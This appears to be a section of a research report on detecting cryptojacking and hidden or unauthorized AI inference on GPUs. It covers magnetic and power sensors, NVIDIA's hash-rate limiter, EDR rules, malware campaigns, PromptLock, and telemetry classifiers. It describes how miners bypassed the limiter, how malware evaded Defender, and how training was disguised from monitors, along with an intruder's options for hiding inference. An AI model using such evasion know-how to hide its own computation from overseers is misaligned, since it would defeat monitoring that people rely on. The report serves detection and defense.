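| Sensor 28 cm from a plastic panel | 98.3% |
| Sensor 24 cm from a metal panel | 91.5% |
| Server room with more than 30 servers | 97.4% |
| GPU models absent from the training data | 83.3% on average |
| Two mining algorithms running at once | 70.6% |
| Miner running alongside very demanding games or graphics tests | Under 50% |

A metal case did little to hide mining because it does not block low-frequency magnetic fields well. MagTracer also detected five unfamiliar mining programs at least 98% of the time, as well as miners for six currencies. When a miner paused for up to 77% of the time, MagTracer still detected it in more than 81% of recordings. Pausing more would have made the miner harder to detect but cut its income to less than a quarter of normal.

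Unfamiliar GPUs were a bigger problem. When Xiao and colleagues trained the classifier only on the GTX 1080 Ti, it detected 49% of mining on an RTX 3070, whose magnetic field contained more noise. A company would need training data for each GPU model it owns. *Unveiling the Superiority of Unsupervised Learning on GPU Cryptojacking Detection*, by Cao, Xu and colleagues, describes a later magnetic detector that uses unsupervised learning, which finds patterns in data without labels.

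The low false-positive rate also calls for some caution. The researchers trained the classifier on 70% of each GPU's recordings and tested it on the rest, so it had probably seen other recordings of the same harmless tasks. Each recording lasts only a second, and a monitor that checked one GPU every second and wrongly flagged 0.31% of the results would produce about 270 false flags a day. Requiring many flags in a row would remove most of them, unless a particular program kept triggering the detector.

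Language models could be one cause of persistent false alarms. The mining signal disappeared when Xiao and colleagues removed either the calculations or the memory reads from Ethash. They conclude that other programs are unlikely to produce the same signal because those programs use memory less heavily. But a GPU generating text with a language model also reads a lot of memory in a repeating cycle. The harmless tasks tested included neural-network training but apparently no language-model inference, so the test doesn't show whether MagTracer would flag inference as mining.

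Xiao and colleagues suggest that one sensor in the middle of a server could monitor all its GPUs, since a standard rack is about 48 centimeters wide and the sensor works at up to 24 centimeters. But their main tests used a computer with one GPU. In a server with eight, the sensor would pick up the magnetic fields of them all, and one GPU that was mining might be hard to detect while the other seven did other work. MagTracer is also designed to detect only GPU mining, not a Monero miner on the main processor.

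### NVIDIA's mining limiter

The largest known attempt to recognize mining on GPUs came from NVIDIA. In early 2021, miners were buying so many graphics cards that gamers struggled to find any. *GeForce Is Made for Gaming, CMP Is Made to Mine* (Wuebbling, 2021) announced that, in response, NVIDIA would make the new RTX 3060 mine Ethereum at about half its normal speed. NVIDIA also introduced a separate line of cards for professional miners.

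The RTX 3060's driver, the software that controls the card, checked running programs for certain features of Ethash, Ethereum's mining algorithm, but NVIDIA did not disclose which ones. ITPro's *Nvidia's RTX 3060 GPU will self-throttle if used for crypto mining* reported that the limiter slowed only Ethash and similar algorithms. TweakTown's *NVIDIA explains 50% crypto mining hash rate drop on GeForce RTX 3060* reported that, to stop owners from removing the limiter, NVIDIA added what it called a "secure handshake" between the driver, the chip and the card's firmware.

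In March 2021, NVIDIA accidentally undermined this protection by releasing a driver for software developers that still contained internal code for switching the limiter off. Laptop Mag's *Nvidia limits Ethereum mining for RTX 3060 again* describes how a later driver restored the limit. NVIDIA then extended the limit to new versions of the RTX 3080, 3070 and 3060 Ti, which it labeled Lite Hash Rate.

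Developers of mining software gradually worked around the limit:

- Within months, a program called NBMiner recovered about 70% of the cards' full Ethereum speed, as TechSpot reported.
- Some miners used the rest of the card's capacity by mining a second currency at the same time.
- In May 2022, the mining company NiceHash released software that removed the limit completely on many of the cards. PC Gamer's *Nvidia's GPU mining limiter has been fully unlocked* gives the speed of an RTX 3080 Ti as 117 million hashes a second, up from 85 to 88 million.
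- NiceHash's first version did not work on the newest form of the limiter, but Tom's Hardware's *NiceHash Announces 90% LHRv3 Unlock for RTX 3050 and 3080 12GB* reported that a later one recovered 90% of the speed on those cards.

Four months after NiceHash's announcement, Ethereum abandoned proof of work, and the limiter no longer had much to limit.

With its mining limiter, NVIDIA showed that a manufacturer can recognize one mining algorithm on its own hardware. It had advantages that an outside security company lacks, including full knowledge of the chip and control over the official drivers. Detection was also easier because every Ethereum miner had to perform the same calculation to earn anything. However, NVIDIA does not appear to have published how often the limiter slowed other programs by mistake.

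Nvidia's hash rate limiter for the RTX 3060 did not detect every mining algorithm. *Cryptominers have already cracked Nvidia's RTX 3060 hash rate limiter* describes early claims that miners had defeated the limiter, but these turned out to involve a currency that uses a different algorithm, Octopus. The limiter was never meant to detect Octopus, so the miners had apparently not bypassed anything. A security product that recognizes specific algorithms would need to add each profitable one as it appeared.

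The accidental driver release exposed a different weakness. Although the limiter's designers had tied three components together, the cards still accepted a genuine NVIDIA driver that switched the limit off. Owners also had plenty of time and a strong financial reason to experiment. An intruder who controls a computer may also be able to change its driver, although one who infects thousands of different machines may not bother.

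Even so, the limiter cost Ethereum miners a substantial part of their income for about a year. A similar limit could make cryptojacking less profitable even if it could be bypassed. It would be harder to apply to unauthorized AI, because neural networks don't all have to perform one exact calculation, as Ethereum miners did. The limiter also slowed people mining legally on their own cards, as NVIDIA intended. A company that wants to stop only unauthorized work would need a way to tell whose work it was slowing down.

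## What software traces do miners and unauthorized AI models leave?

Hardware readings can identify the type of work a machine is doing, but they do not show how a program reached the machine or who started it. EDR software records this. A few of its records, such as the address of a mining pool, are strong evidence of mining. Most of the others are evidence of an intruder and would look similar if the intruder ran a neural network instead. An employee who installs a language model without permission leaves fewer suspicious traces, because colleagues may be using the same software with permission.

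### How EDR reaches a verdict

An EDR product has a small program, called an agent, on each endpoint. The agent records events and sends them to a central system:

- each process that starts, with its user account, the process that started it and its command line (the text that launches a program and sets its options)
- files that programs write, and changes to the list of programs that start automatically
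- drivers that the operating system loads
- attempts by one program to put code into another's memory
- network connections, with the address at the other end

A single event rarely proves an intrusion, because a web server may start a command shell for routine maintenance and shells often download files. Datadog, which sells monitoring software for cloud systems, tags each event with a key that links it to others from the same chain of processes. If an intruder exploits a flaw in a web application and then changes the list of scheduled jobs, the analyst sees both events together.

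The product then scores the chain. Datadog's *Cryptomining attack chain detected* is a published rule with three levels:

| Severity | What has to appear together |
|---|---|
| Medium | A mining program and a connection to a mining pool |
| High | The same, plus a change that keeps the miner running after a restart |
| Critical | All of these, plus changes to system settings that speed up mining |

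It replaces *Crypto miner process observed*, which Datadog deprecated in May 2026 and which raised an alert for a miner's command line alone.

A simple calculation shows why a chain is stronger evidence than its parts. Each new sign changes the odds that a computer is mining:

new odds = old odds × (share of mining computers with the sign ÷ share of harmless computers with it)

Suppose one computer in 1,000 is mining, so the odds are 1 to 999. If a new scheduled task appears on 80% of mining computers and 4% of harmless ones, finding one multiplies the odds by 20, which raises the probability of mining to only 2%. If the computer also connects to an unfamiliar server, as 90% of mining computers and 3% of harmless ones do, the probability rises to 38%. Finding code injected into another program, which appears on 50% of mining computers and 0.5% of harmless ones, then raises it to 98%.

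The calculation assumes that these signs occur independently on harmless computers, but they often appear together. An administrator who installs a remote-support tool may create a scheduled task and open a connection to an unfamiliar server within the same minute. A product that counts these as separate evidence will score the computer too high.

### Evidence of mining

The most specific evidence is text. Mining software needs a pool address and an algorithm, and people often supply them on the command line. Roth (2021), in *Potential Crypto Mining Activity*, searches for such text on Windows, using Sigma, an open format for detection rules. The text includes:

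- "stratum+tcp://", which begins an address in Stratum, the protocol miners use to communicate with pools
- "--algo=rx/0", which selects Monero's RandomX algorithm
- "--donate-level=0", which stops XMRig from giving some of its computing time to its developers
- "-o pool.", which begins the name of a pool server

Even this text can appear in a harmless command. A programmer compiling a file called pool.c may type "-o pool.o", which contains the same characters as the option for naming a pool. Fortinet's *PH RULE Windows Crypto Mining Indicators* uses similar patterns but ignores commands that mention pool.c, pool.o or the gcc compiler.

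Rules like these can miss a miner that reads its settings from a file. Unit 42's *Vidar Stealer Unmasked* describes criminals who distributed XMRig in April 2026 with fake copies of pirated software. The miner's command line named only a configuration file, and its program name imitated Microsoft's updater for the Edge browser. A list of known malicious files would also have been little help, because the first 43 samples Unit 42 found came from 27 different builds. The miner still connected to a well-known public pool, so network monitoring could have found it.

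Other signs vary in what they point to:

| Sign | Points mainly to | Harmless explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Pool address or mining algorithm in a command line | Mining | Permitted mining |
| Changes to processor registers that control prefetching | Mining | Performance tuning |
| WinRing0 driver | Mining, weakly | Hardware monitoring |
| Large memory pages | Memory-heavy work | Databases, virtual machines |
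| Hours of full processor load | Heavy computing | Video encoding, simulations |
| Code injected into a trusted program | An intruder | Debugging or security tools |
| New startup entries | Any installed program | Automatic updates |
| Stopping security software or limiting its scans | An intruder | An administrator fixing a conflict |

The register changes speed up mining by switching off prefetchers, circuits that predict which data a program will need next and load it into the cache. RandomX reads memory in an unpredictable order, so the predictions are usually wrong and the prefetched data pushes useful data out of the cache. Trellix's *Technical Deep Dive* reports that the customized XMRig miner from late 2025 switched off two prefetchers, and puts the gain in hashing speed at 15 to 50%. An intruder who left the registers alone to avoid attention would therefore earn 13 to 33% less.

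To change the registers, the miner loaded WinRing0, an old driver with a flaw that lets any user write to them. Hardware monitoring programs have used the same driver to read temperatures, so its presence alone is weak evidence of mining. In *Linux Crypto Mining Indicators*, Roth (2021) looks for the Linux equivalent, a command that XMRig runs to allow register writes.

Large memory pages also speed up RandomX. An operating system normally divides memory into 4 KiB pages, so RandomX's dataset of about 2 GiB takes up about 524,000 pages, and the processor must keep looking up their locations. With 2 MiB pages, the dataset takes up only about 1,000. Databases use large pages for the same reason. Datadog's rule includes system tuning in general but does not mention large pages.

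Sustained processor load is even weaker evidence. In its older rule, Datadog advised analysts to check for it only after the command line had triggered an alert.

### A GPU mining campaign from 2026

Microsoft (2026) described a campaign aimed at people likely to own powerful graphics cards. The intruders used more than 150 domains to offer fake downloads of utilities such as HWMonitor and FurMark. Victims found the sites through manipulated search results and, in some cases, apparently through links in chatbots' answers. The attack then proceeded as follows:

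1. The download contained the real utility and a malicious library file. When the user opened the utility, it loaded the library, which installed ScreenConnect, a legitimate program for controlling a computer remotely.
2. Through ScreenConnect, the intruder copied malware to the PC. The malware hid its files and created three scheduled tasks, two registry entries and a startup shortcut, any of which could restart it.
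3. It added folders and 13 program names to the list of items that Microsoft Defender does not scan.
4. It used process hollowing, the technique from the Mehcrypt case, to run inside one of seven Microsoft programming tools.
5. It sent the intruder a description of the PC, including the GPU model, the GPU's temperature and the installed antivirus product.
6. It downloaded one of three GPU mining programs and started mining.

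Every five seconds, the malware checked its startup entries and replaced any that were missing, so deleting one scheduled task had little effect. At the same interval, it checked whether to pause mining. It stopped the miner when someone was using the PC or another program was using the GPU heavily, so an owner investigating a noisy fan would probably have found the GPU idle.

Microsoft lists 12 suspicious activities from the campaign and Defender's alert for each. Only one alert, "Trojan:MSIL/CoinMiner!MS", identified mining. The others covered activities such as the unexpected library, the scheduled tasks, the limits on scanning and the injected code. If the intruders had downloaded a language model instead of a miner, the other 11 activities could have been the same.

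The limits on scanning did contain a clue to the intruders' purpose, because the 13 program names included two GPU miners, lolMiner and gminer. An analyst who read the full list would have known what to look for. Microsoft lists the alerts but does not say how many a typical infection raised, or how many came before mining began.

### Traces of a local AI model

To run a language model, a computer needs the model's weights and a runtime, the program that loads the weights and performs inference. Ollama and llama.cpp are popular runtimes for PCs, while vLLM is more common on servers.

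Splunk, which makes software for searching security logs, publishes a rule called *Windows Local LLM Framework Execution* that identifies runtimes by name, including Ollama, LM Studio, llama.cpp and several others. The rule also searches command lines for words such as "huggingface". It does not check whether the program is using a GPU.

Because the rule matches names, it can miss programs that are not on its list, such as vLLM and llama-server, the program that llama.cpp normally uses to serve a model. It would still match llama-server if the command line included a folder called llama.cpp. Splunk also warns that the rule can match unrelated programs, such as one called "llama-backup". The rule is off by default, and when a customer turns it on, it produces results for analysts to search through instead of raising alerts.

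Weight files are harder to overlook because they are so large:

size in bytes ≈ number of weights × bits per weight ÷ 8

Splunk's *PromptLock PoC Ransomware*, an analysis of malware that calls a language model, gives the size of OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b as about 13 GB. At 100 megabits a second, the model would take about 17 minutes to download, whereas a mining program would take seconds. Some smaller language models are less than 2 GB.

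Splunk's *LLM Model File Creation* looks for new files in common weight formats, such as GGUF. Renaming a file could defeat a check of its extension, but a scanner that reads the contents can still recognize a renamed GGUF file because every GGUF file begins with the same four letters. A rule that looks only for new files would miss weights already on the computer when monitoring began. A list of known model files would be incomplete, since Splunk's *Trust at Inference Time* counted 156,838 GGUF models on the model-sharing site Hugging Face in January 2026.

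A weight file shows only that someone could run a model, so evidence of use has to come from the running process. On an NVIDIA GPU, software that runs a model typically loads CUDA, NVIDIA's software for general calculations, and often cuBLAS, a library for multiplying matrices. Many GPU miners also use CUDA, but most don't need cuBLAS, so cuBLAS is better evidence of a neural network.

However, many ordinary applications now contain neural networks. Microsoft (2025) released Windows ML to help developers run models on users' own PCs, and NVIDIA said its part of the system could reach more than 100 million Windows devices. Loading an AI library is therefore normal for a photo editor but worth investigating in a program with no clear need for one, such as a printing service.

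A runtime also tends to keep the weights in GPU memory between prompts, because reloading many gigabytes would delay the next answer. A process that holds 13 GB of GPU memory for hours while doing very little computation may be an idle language model or a 3D design program that someone left open.

Many runtimes listen for requests on a port, a numbered channel for network connections. Ollama normally uses port 11434, but the user can change the number and other software can use 11434, so an agent needs to identify the process that opened the port. Requests from another computer deserve more attention than local ones because they mean that someone is using the model remotely.

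Splunk's *Suspicious Local LLM Frameworks* combines evidence from processes, weight files, network connections and lookups of model-download sites. Together, these signs can establish that a model is present with much more confidence than any one of them alone. But an approved developer's laptop may show all of them, so finding them all may not mean anything is wrong. Add-ons for programming tools can also include a model runtime, so the laptop's owner may not know it is there.

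An organization therefore needs an inventory of approved AI software. Splunk recommends recording which frameworks and users are approved in each role or department. An entry saying only "Ollama is allowed" would also cover an intruder using a copy already on the PC. A more useful entry would list which accounts may run Ollama, which models they may load and whether other computers may connect.

### Products that list AI software

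Some security products now compile part of this inventory automatically. In 2026, Microsoft Defender gained a preview feature that finds AI agents and related software on Windows devices. The feature will require a Defender for Endpoint Plan 2 license (Miller, 2026, *Find and Secure Local AI Tools with Defender for Endpoint*).

Microsoft says in its release notes that the feature covers "local AI runtimes", but its list of supported software includes only one of the main ones, Ollama Desktop, and omits llama.cpp and vLLM. The feature also works only on Windows devices that an organization has enrolled in Defender, whereas vLLM normally runs on Linux. In September 2026, Microsoft announced more ways to discover and control local AI agents, so coverage may have improved.

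Most of the other programs on the list, such as Claude Code and ChatGPT Desktop, usually send prompts to a company's servers, so finding one on a laptop does not mean the laptop is running a model. Microsoft designed the inventory mainly to show which files and services AI agents can reach. The inventory would need to cover many more runtimes to help find unauthorized inference.

CrowdStrike has a similar feature in general release. It finds language-model runtimes, AI applications and agents, and shows each one's privileges and connections. Neither company appears to have published how often its inventory misses a runtime.

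Elastic's *Connection to Common Large Language Model Endpoints* (2025) is a detection rule that flags unsigned programs and common scripting tools when they look up the address of a well-known language-model service. The rule would not detect a model running on the same computer, because using it requires no such lookup.

### PromptLock

In August 2025, ESET (2025) announced that it had found the first known AI-powered ransomware, which it named PromptLock. The program uses Ollama to send prompts to gpt-oss-20b, and the model writes short scripts that search for files, copy them to the intruder and encrypt them. ESET had found samples on VirusTotal, a service that scans uploaded files with many antivirus products, but had not seen the program in any attack.

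Raz, Udeshi and colleagues then told ESET that their academic prototype closely resembled the samples. They had built it to find out whether a language model could carry out a ransomware attack without human help (*Ransomware 3.0*, 2025).

The discovery came from program files that ESET found, not from a running model. The files contained evidence that the program depended on a model, but not the model itself. Splunk's researchers extracted the prompts from a sample and found the fixed address of an Ollama server. A scanner can look for such text only if it has a copy of the program.

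The model can run on a computer other than the victim's, although ESET described it as running "locally". In their experiments, Raz and colleagues ran theirs on a separate machine with two NVIDIA L40 GPUs. The victims' computers were much less powerful, and one was a Raspberry Pi.

The researchers recorded performance counters, disk activity, system calls and network traffic on a simulated company server during an attack. Counter and disk activity stayed low apart from a few spikes, and network traffic stayed below 30 kilobytes a second. The largest spike came while the program was waiting for the model, so the researchers attributed it to unrelated background activity. Counters on the victim's computer could not have revealed the inference, because it ran on another machine.

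Running the model on the victim's computer would have been much easier to notice. When Splunk tested PromptLock with Ollama on a virtual machine with 16 GB of memory, responses were slow and sometimes timed out, so the researchers submitted the prompts by hand. Splunk considers a 13 GB download impractical for malware and suggests that intruders would do better to use models their victims had already installed. The runtime and weights might then be on the approved list, and the best clue would be an unfamiliar program sending prompts to the model.

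Two of the rules that Splunk published for PromptLock detect its effects on files rather than the model itself. One detects files uploaded with curl, a common transfer tool, and the other requires at least 100 deletions of certain file types. In the attack that Raz and colleagues recorded, the program encrypted only nine files and overwrote them in place, so the deletion rule would have missed it. Raz and colleagues recommend monitoring access to sensitive files, planting decoy files and restricting connections to language models.

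### Computers without an agent

EDR records only what happens while its agent is running. *Codex Red*, by the security company Huntress, describes a Linux computer whose owner installed Huntress' agent in March 2026, when at least two groups of intruders already had access. Huntress thinks one miner had probably been there since 2024. The company's evidence includes the miner's compile date, which shows the earliest possible date of infection but not the actual one.

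The day before installing the agent, the owner had complained to Codex, OpenAI's programming tool, about loud fans. Codex limited the processor's speed, which quieted the fans but left the miner running. The miner used a private pool, so a list of known pool addresses might not have identified it either.

The new agent immediately raised alerts, but some were for Codex's troubleshooting commands, which looked much like the commands an intruder would use to explore the system. Analysts had to compare the alerts with Codex's session logs to tell Codex's activity from the intruders'. The intruders tried to stop the agent and later deleted more than 40 log files.

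Huntress could not work out how the intruders first got in because the agent was installed so late. It found a likely answer only in April, when one of the groups reinfected the rebuilt computer, apparently through a flaw in a web application that the owner had not updated.

The same problem could affect a GPU server that a research team set up for itself, or a rented cloud machine that nobody enrolled in the company's EDR system. There appear to be no public figures on how many GPU servers lack an EDR agent. A company can look for its own unmonitored servers by comparing the computers that report to its EDR system with its purchase records, cloud bills and network logs.

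## Which hardware readings distinguish AI inference from other work?

A language model running on a GPU uses the hardware in a recognizable pattern. It holds a large, constant block of memory, computes intensively for a moment while processing a prompt, then spends most of its time fetching weights from memory while generating the answer. Researchers have classified AI work from GPU readings with 97 to 98% accuracy, but they were mainly trying to detect training. No published study appears to have tested whether a monitor can detect inference that someone is hiding.

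### Prefill and decode

A runtime loads a model's weights into GPU memory before running the model. A model with 8 billion weights at 16 bits each takes up 16 GB. If the server's disk reads 5 GB a second, loading takes about three seconds, and NVML would show a jump in memory use and heavy traffic to the card. The weights then normally stay in memory until the runtime closes.

Inference has two phases. In the first, called prefill, the model processes the whole prompt at once. Prompts consist of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and each weight needs about two arithmetic operations per token, a multiplication and an addition. A model with 8 billion weights therefore needs about 16 trillion operations (8 billion × 2 × 1,000) to process a prompt of 1,000 tokens.

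SemiAnalysis' *NVIDIA H100 SXM* lists the speed of the H100, a common data-center GPU, as 989 trillion 16-bit operations a second and its memory bandwidth as 3.35 TB a second. At those rates, the arithmetic for this prompt would take at least 16 milliseconds and reading the weights once would take about 5, so arithmetic speed limits prefill.

In the second phase, decode, the model generates the answer one token at a time, because each token depends on the ones before it. The GPU has to read all 16 GB of weights for every token, so memory bandwidth sets the limit:

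maximum tokens per second = 3,350 GB per second ÷ 16 GB = 209

At that speed, the GPU performs 209 × 16 billion = 3.3 trillion operations a second, or about 0.3% of its peak. NVML could still report 100% utilization, because a program is running the whole time.

Decode also lasts much longer than prefill. Generating a 300-token answer takes at least 1.4 seconds, nearly 90 times as long as prefill for the 1,000-token prompt. Telemetry from a chatbot with one user would therefore show mostly decode and idle time.

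### Serving many users at once

A company that runs a language model usually answers many people at once. The GPU can then use each reading of the weights to produce one token for every conversation. If the weights were the only data it read, 32 conversations would produce 32 times as many tokens as one and need 32 times as much arithmetic. The GPU would reach its arithmetic limit at about 295 conversations.

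During AI inference, the GPU stores intermediate results for each conversation in a KV cache so that it doesn't have to reprocess earlier text for every new token. Conversations generally have separate caches, and the GPU has to read them all. According to *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (2026), memory bandwidth therefore limits attention, the part of the model that uses the cache, no matter how many conversations the GPU handles.

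Suppose each cache takes up 0.25 GB, which is about what Llama 3.1 8B needs for 2,000 tokens. The H100's limits during decode are then:

| Conversations at once | Data read per step | Tokens per second for each user | Tokens per second in total | Share of peak arithmetic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16.25 GB | 206 | 206 | 0.3% |
| 32 | 24 GB | 140 | 4,467 | 7% |
| 128 | 48 GB | 70 | 8,933 | 14% |
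| 240 | 76 GB | 44 | 10,579 | 17% |

The last row nearly fills the H100's 80 GB of memory. Even with unlimited memory for more conversations, the arithmetic rate would never exceed about 22% of its peak.

Measurements show the same imbalance. *SLIM* (2026) tested decode under heavy loads with Mistral-7B, a model of similar size. The GPU used close to 80% of its memory bandwidth on average, while its tensor cores, the circuits that multiply matrices, were active less than 30% of the time. With 32 conversations, *HAWK* (2026) measured tensor-core use of 22% in attention and 35% in another major step. The tensor-core figures measure how busy the circuits were, so they are not directly comparable with the table's share of peak arithmetic.

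Serving many users also makes the two phases harder to tell apart, because the GPU can process one person's prompt while it generates answers for others. A busy company model would keep the GPU loaded fairly continuously, whereas an intruder's private model might run for a few seconds and then sit idle for an hour. A detector trained on only one of these patterns could easily miss the other.

### What the standard readings can show

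NVML's basic readings do not show how much of a GPU's arithmetic capacity or memory bandwidth is in use. The "memory utilization" figure is the share of time the GPU spent reading or writing memory, regardless of how much data it moved. On the H100 and newer GPUs, NVML can also report tensor-core activity and the percentage of memory bandwidth in use, but Rahman and Tajdari's nine readings include neither. A monitor relying on the basic readings must infer the phase from less direct evidence, such as power and clock speed.

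The prefill and decode phases of inference are sometimes easy to tell apart. *AIMeter* (2025) ran Llama 2 7B with a 15-second pause between the two phases. During prefill, power peaked nearly 90 watts higher than during decode, and the clock was slower and more variable.

On smaller hardware, the difference in power between prefill and decode can disappear. *Seeing is Free, Speaking is Not* (2026) found that average power was about the same in both phases on a laptop's RTX 3070 and on a Jetson, a small NVIDIA computer for devices such as robots. Decode does little arithmetic, but it moves a lot of data, which also uses a lot of power. *HAWK* likewise found that power did not closely follow how efficiently the GPU was computing. Neither a fixed wattage nor a fixed gap between the phases will therefore identify inference on every GPU.

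The pattern also changes with the user's requests. *A Systematic Characterization of LLM Inference on GPUs* (2025) found that prefill time grew in proportion to the number of tokens the model had not already cached, and that total energy grew in proportion to the length of the answer. Summarizing a long report produces a long prefill and a short decode, while writing a story from a one-line request produces a short prefill and a long decode.

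A 16-millisecond prefill takes up less than 2% of a one-second NVML reading, so it hardly changes the average. A prompt of 100,000 tokens would need at least 1.6 seconds of arithmetic and would be much easier to see.

Data traffic to and from the card is another possible clue. In the L40S experiment with the unrealistic "proxy miner", *Enhancing Edge AI System Security with a Stacked Hardware Security Controller* recorded 627 KB a second leaving the card during "inference" and 41 KB a second during "mining". Real language models may not show this gap, because they only need to send back a few bytes for each token.

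Other programs produce some of the same readings as AI inference. Many scientific simulations read memory constantly and do little arithmetic, as Ethash mining did, and 3D design programs can hold many gigabytes in memory for hours. The most informative evidence is probably the sequence of events: many gigabytes are loaded into memory, memory use stays constant, and bursts of work begin and end with individual requests.

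### Two classifiers that look for training

The most detailed tests come from Rahman and Tajdari, who used NVML, and Gargiulo and Kulp, who clamped a current probe around a GPU's power cables. Both pairs of researchers trained random forests on labeled recordings:

| | Rahman and Tajdari | Gargiulo and Kulp |
|---|---|---|
| Readings | Nine NVML readings, once a second | Current, 10 million times a second |
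| Hardware | Nine NVIDIA GPU models | One NVIDIA H200 |
| Training | 867 runs, including 421 disguised | 510 recordings, plus 680 disguised |
| Inference | 352 runs | 170 recordings |
| Other work | 185 runs, including 36 of mining | 250 recordings, none of mining |
| Categories in the main score | Training, everything else | Training, inference, non-AI |
| Test data | Runs absent from the training data | AI models absent from the training data |
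| Accuracy | 98.2% | 97% |

Inference and mining both count as "everything else", so a classifier could mistake every language model for a miner and still score 98.2%. The false-positive rate also does not show how often a monitor would mistake a video game for a language model.

Rahman and Tajdari also designed a two-stage version of their classifier. The first stage separates AI from other work, largely by memory use, power and sustained activity. The second separates training from inference by how the readings change over time. The first stage is more relevant to finding a hidden model, but the paper gives no separate score for it.

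The 98.2% figure covers 1,396 of the 1,404 runs, so it must include at least 413 disguised ones, although the paper presents it as the result before anyone disguised the training. When Rahman and Tajdari used only ordinary programs and held out one at a time, average accuracy was 97.6%. That average better indicates how the classifier handles unfamiliar software, but it still measures only whether the classifier detects training.

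The classifier worked well on unfamiliar GPU models if it had been trained on several others. Rahman and Tajdari left each of the nine GPU models out of the training data in turn, and accuracy on the missing model was always above 99%. Many of the same programs had probably run on the other eight, so this tested the classifier on unfamiliar hardware more than on unfamiliar programs. Classifiers trained on a single consumer GPU were often less than 50% accurate on data-center GPUs.

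Rahman and Tajdari also showed why a simple rule based on operations per byte of memory traffic would fail. They calculated this ratio for 286 non-training setups on an H100, and 101 fell within the range for training. Some language-model prefill had almost the same ratio as training, while decode had a far lower one. Someone monitoring this ratio alone might mistake prefill for training and decode for a memory-heavy simulation.

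Their 264 runs of language-model inference covered models from the small TinyLlama to DeepSeek-V3, which has 671 billion parameters. They did not test a server answering many users at once, which is how most companies run language models.

Gargiulo and Kulp's score is more relevant to finding inference, because they separated inference from training and non-AI work. The F1 score averaged 95.5% over the three categories, so the score for inference was at least 86.5%, which is what it would be if the other two were perfect. Labeling every recording as training would have been only 55% accurate.

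However, they recorded only the prefill stage of inference, without decode. Each model processed sequences of 512 tokens, usually eight at a time, and never generated an answer. In the H100 example, decode takes up about 99% of the time needed to answer a 1,000-token prompt with 300 tokens, so the experiment left out most of what a chatbot's GPU does.

The 25 non-AI workloads also covered a narrow range. Apart from an idle GPU, they were basic operations such as sorting, copying data and multiplying matrices, and none were complete applications such as games or rendering software. The results therefore show that current can distinguish prefill from training and from these operations, but not that it can distinguish a working chatbot from a miner.

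A current probe may nevertheless detect decode better than NVML does. Each decode step repeats nearly the same calculations, so generating 209 tokens a second could produce a 209 Hz pattern. The probe can follow signals above 34 Hz, whereas one NVML reading a second would miss them. MagTracer (Xiao et al.) used a similar rhythm to detect mining, but nobody appears to have tried this for hidden language models. The frequency would also change with the size of the model and the number of users, making it harder to search for than that of a known mining algorithm.

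Such a detector might not need expensive equipment. When Gargiulo and Kulp reduced the sampling rate to about 38,000 readings a second, close to MagTracer's rate, the classifier was still 94.6% accurate. They did not test it on a second GPU, so its accuracy on other hardware is unknown.

### What disguise tests say about inference

Both pairs of researchers tried to disguise training, using methods such as slowing it down, mixing it with inference and imitating other programs. Rahman and Tajdari tested 20 groups of disguises. Without examples of disguised training, their classifier missed some of them completely. After learning from the other disguises, it detected unfamiliar ones 95.2% of the time on average, excluding those designed with knowledge of how the classifier worked.

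Training was hardest to detect when it updated only a small part of the model and ran a lot of inference around the updates. Rahman and Tajdari's classifier detected this disguise about 43% of the time when its training data had no examples of it. Gargiulo and Kulp detected a similar disguise 48 to 88% of the time, and at least 98% after adding a rule that checked for a brief dip in power during the weight update. Their four disguises slowed training by 28 to 69% on the models for which they measured the slowdown.

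Some disguised runs also left evidence outside the GPU. Rahman and Tajdari compared a desktop computer's total power use, measured by a smart plug, with the GPU power reported by NVML. The difference was 68 to 80 watts for ordinary AI and scientific programs, but it rose to 180 to 230 watts in these disguised runs because they kept the CPU busy.

None of these detection rates applies to hidden inference. Training has to update the model's weights, and a monitor can look for that update. Inference has no equivalent step, so a monitor has to identify it partly by the absence of an update, which is also true of games and simulations.

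An intruder hiding inference would also face different tradeoffs. A smaller model would use less memory but give worse answers, and a slower one would delay them. Lowering the GPU's power might not slow inference much, since *Seeing is believing* (Chen, Chien and colleagues, 2025) found that power limits slowed decode less than prefill. Ethereum miners similarly lost little speed when they lowered their GPU clocks. A detector that looked only for high power could miss a model run this way, though the model's weights would still take up memory.

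Monitoring a whole building does not yet distinguish inference from other work either. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, looked for the regular rhythm of training steps in simulated power readings. They detected at least 96% of undisguised training runs, with a false-positive rate of 1% when the operator had declared the work as inference. They treated inference as background and did not try to detect it.

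### Measuring the size of a model

Detailed GPU counters could reveal more than whether a model is running. *Wave* (Xu, Gong and colleagues, 2026) uses them to check models during inference. Rahman and Tajdari say it identifies inference workloads with 87 to 93% accuracy. Its code repository (sept-usc's *Wave*) describes a more specific task, checking whether a model is larger or smaller than its claimed size.

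Wave uses a profiler to record the arithmetic and memory traffic of individual GPU operations, then works out which model dimensions could have produced those readings. A cloud customer might use it to check that a provider has not substituted a smaller, cheaper model. To test whether Wave could verify a claimed minimum model size, the researchers used versions of GPT-2, Llama and Qwen on three NVIDIA GPUs. They checked whether it accepted a claimed minimum 25% below the real size and rejected one 25% above it.

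They also tested a disguise that randomly split a model's large calculations into smaller ones, which could make the model look smaller. Wave's data included decode, unlike Gargiulo and Kulp's recordings, but each run generated only two tokens.

By Rahman and Tajdari's figures, Wave, the slow profiler-based system they cite, would make a one-minute job take 13 to 54 minutes. That slowdown might be acceptable for an occasional check of a known model, but not for monitoring every GPU in a company. Wave also starts with a program that the verifier already knows is performing inference, so it does not address how to find such a program.

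A compromise might be to collect only the two broad measurements that NVML offers on newer GPUs, memory bandwidth and tensor-core activity. Heavy memory traffic with little tensor-core activity would be consistent with decode, and a regular rhythm or a large, constant memory allocation would be further evidence. Rahman and Tajdari suggest adding tensor-core readings from NVIDIA's data-center monitoring software but did not test them.

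### Detectors that learn normal behavior

A one-class detector would need no examples of hidden inference. *Can GPU Telemetry Verify LLM Training?* describes one fitted to power readings from training Llama models on a single GPU. The detector measures how far a new recording is from those examples. Recordings of training a Qwen language model were close to them, while recordings of inference and of training ResNet-50, an image-recognition network, were farther away. Training BERT, an older language model, was near the boundary.

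Inference stood out from training in this test, which is encouraging for a company that uses a GPU only for training. But training ResNet-50 also stood out, so a large distance shows that the work is different but not that it is inference. The detector would also need new examples if the company changed what it normally ran.

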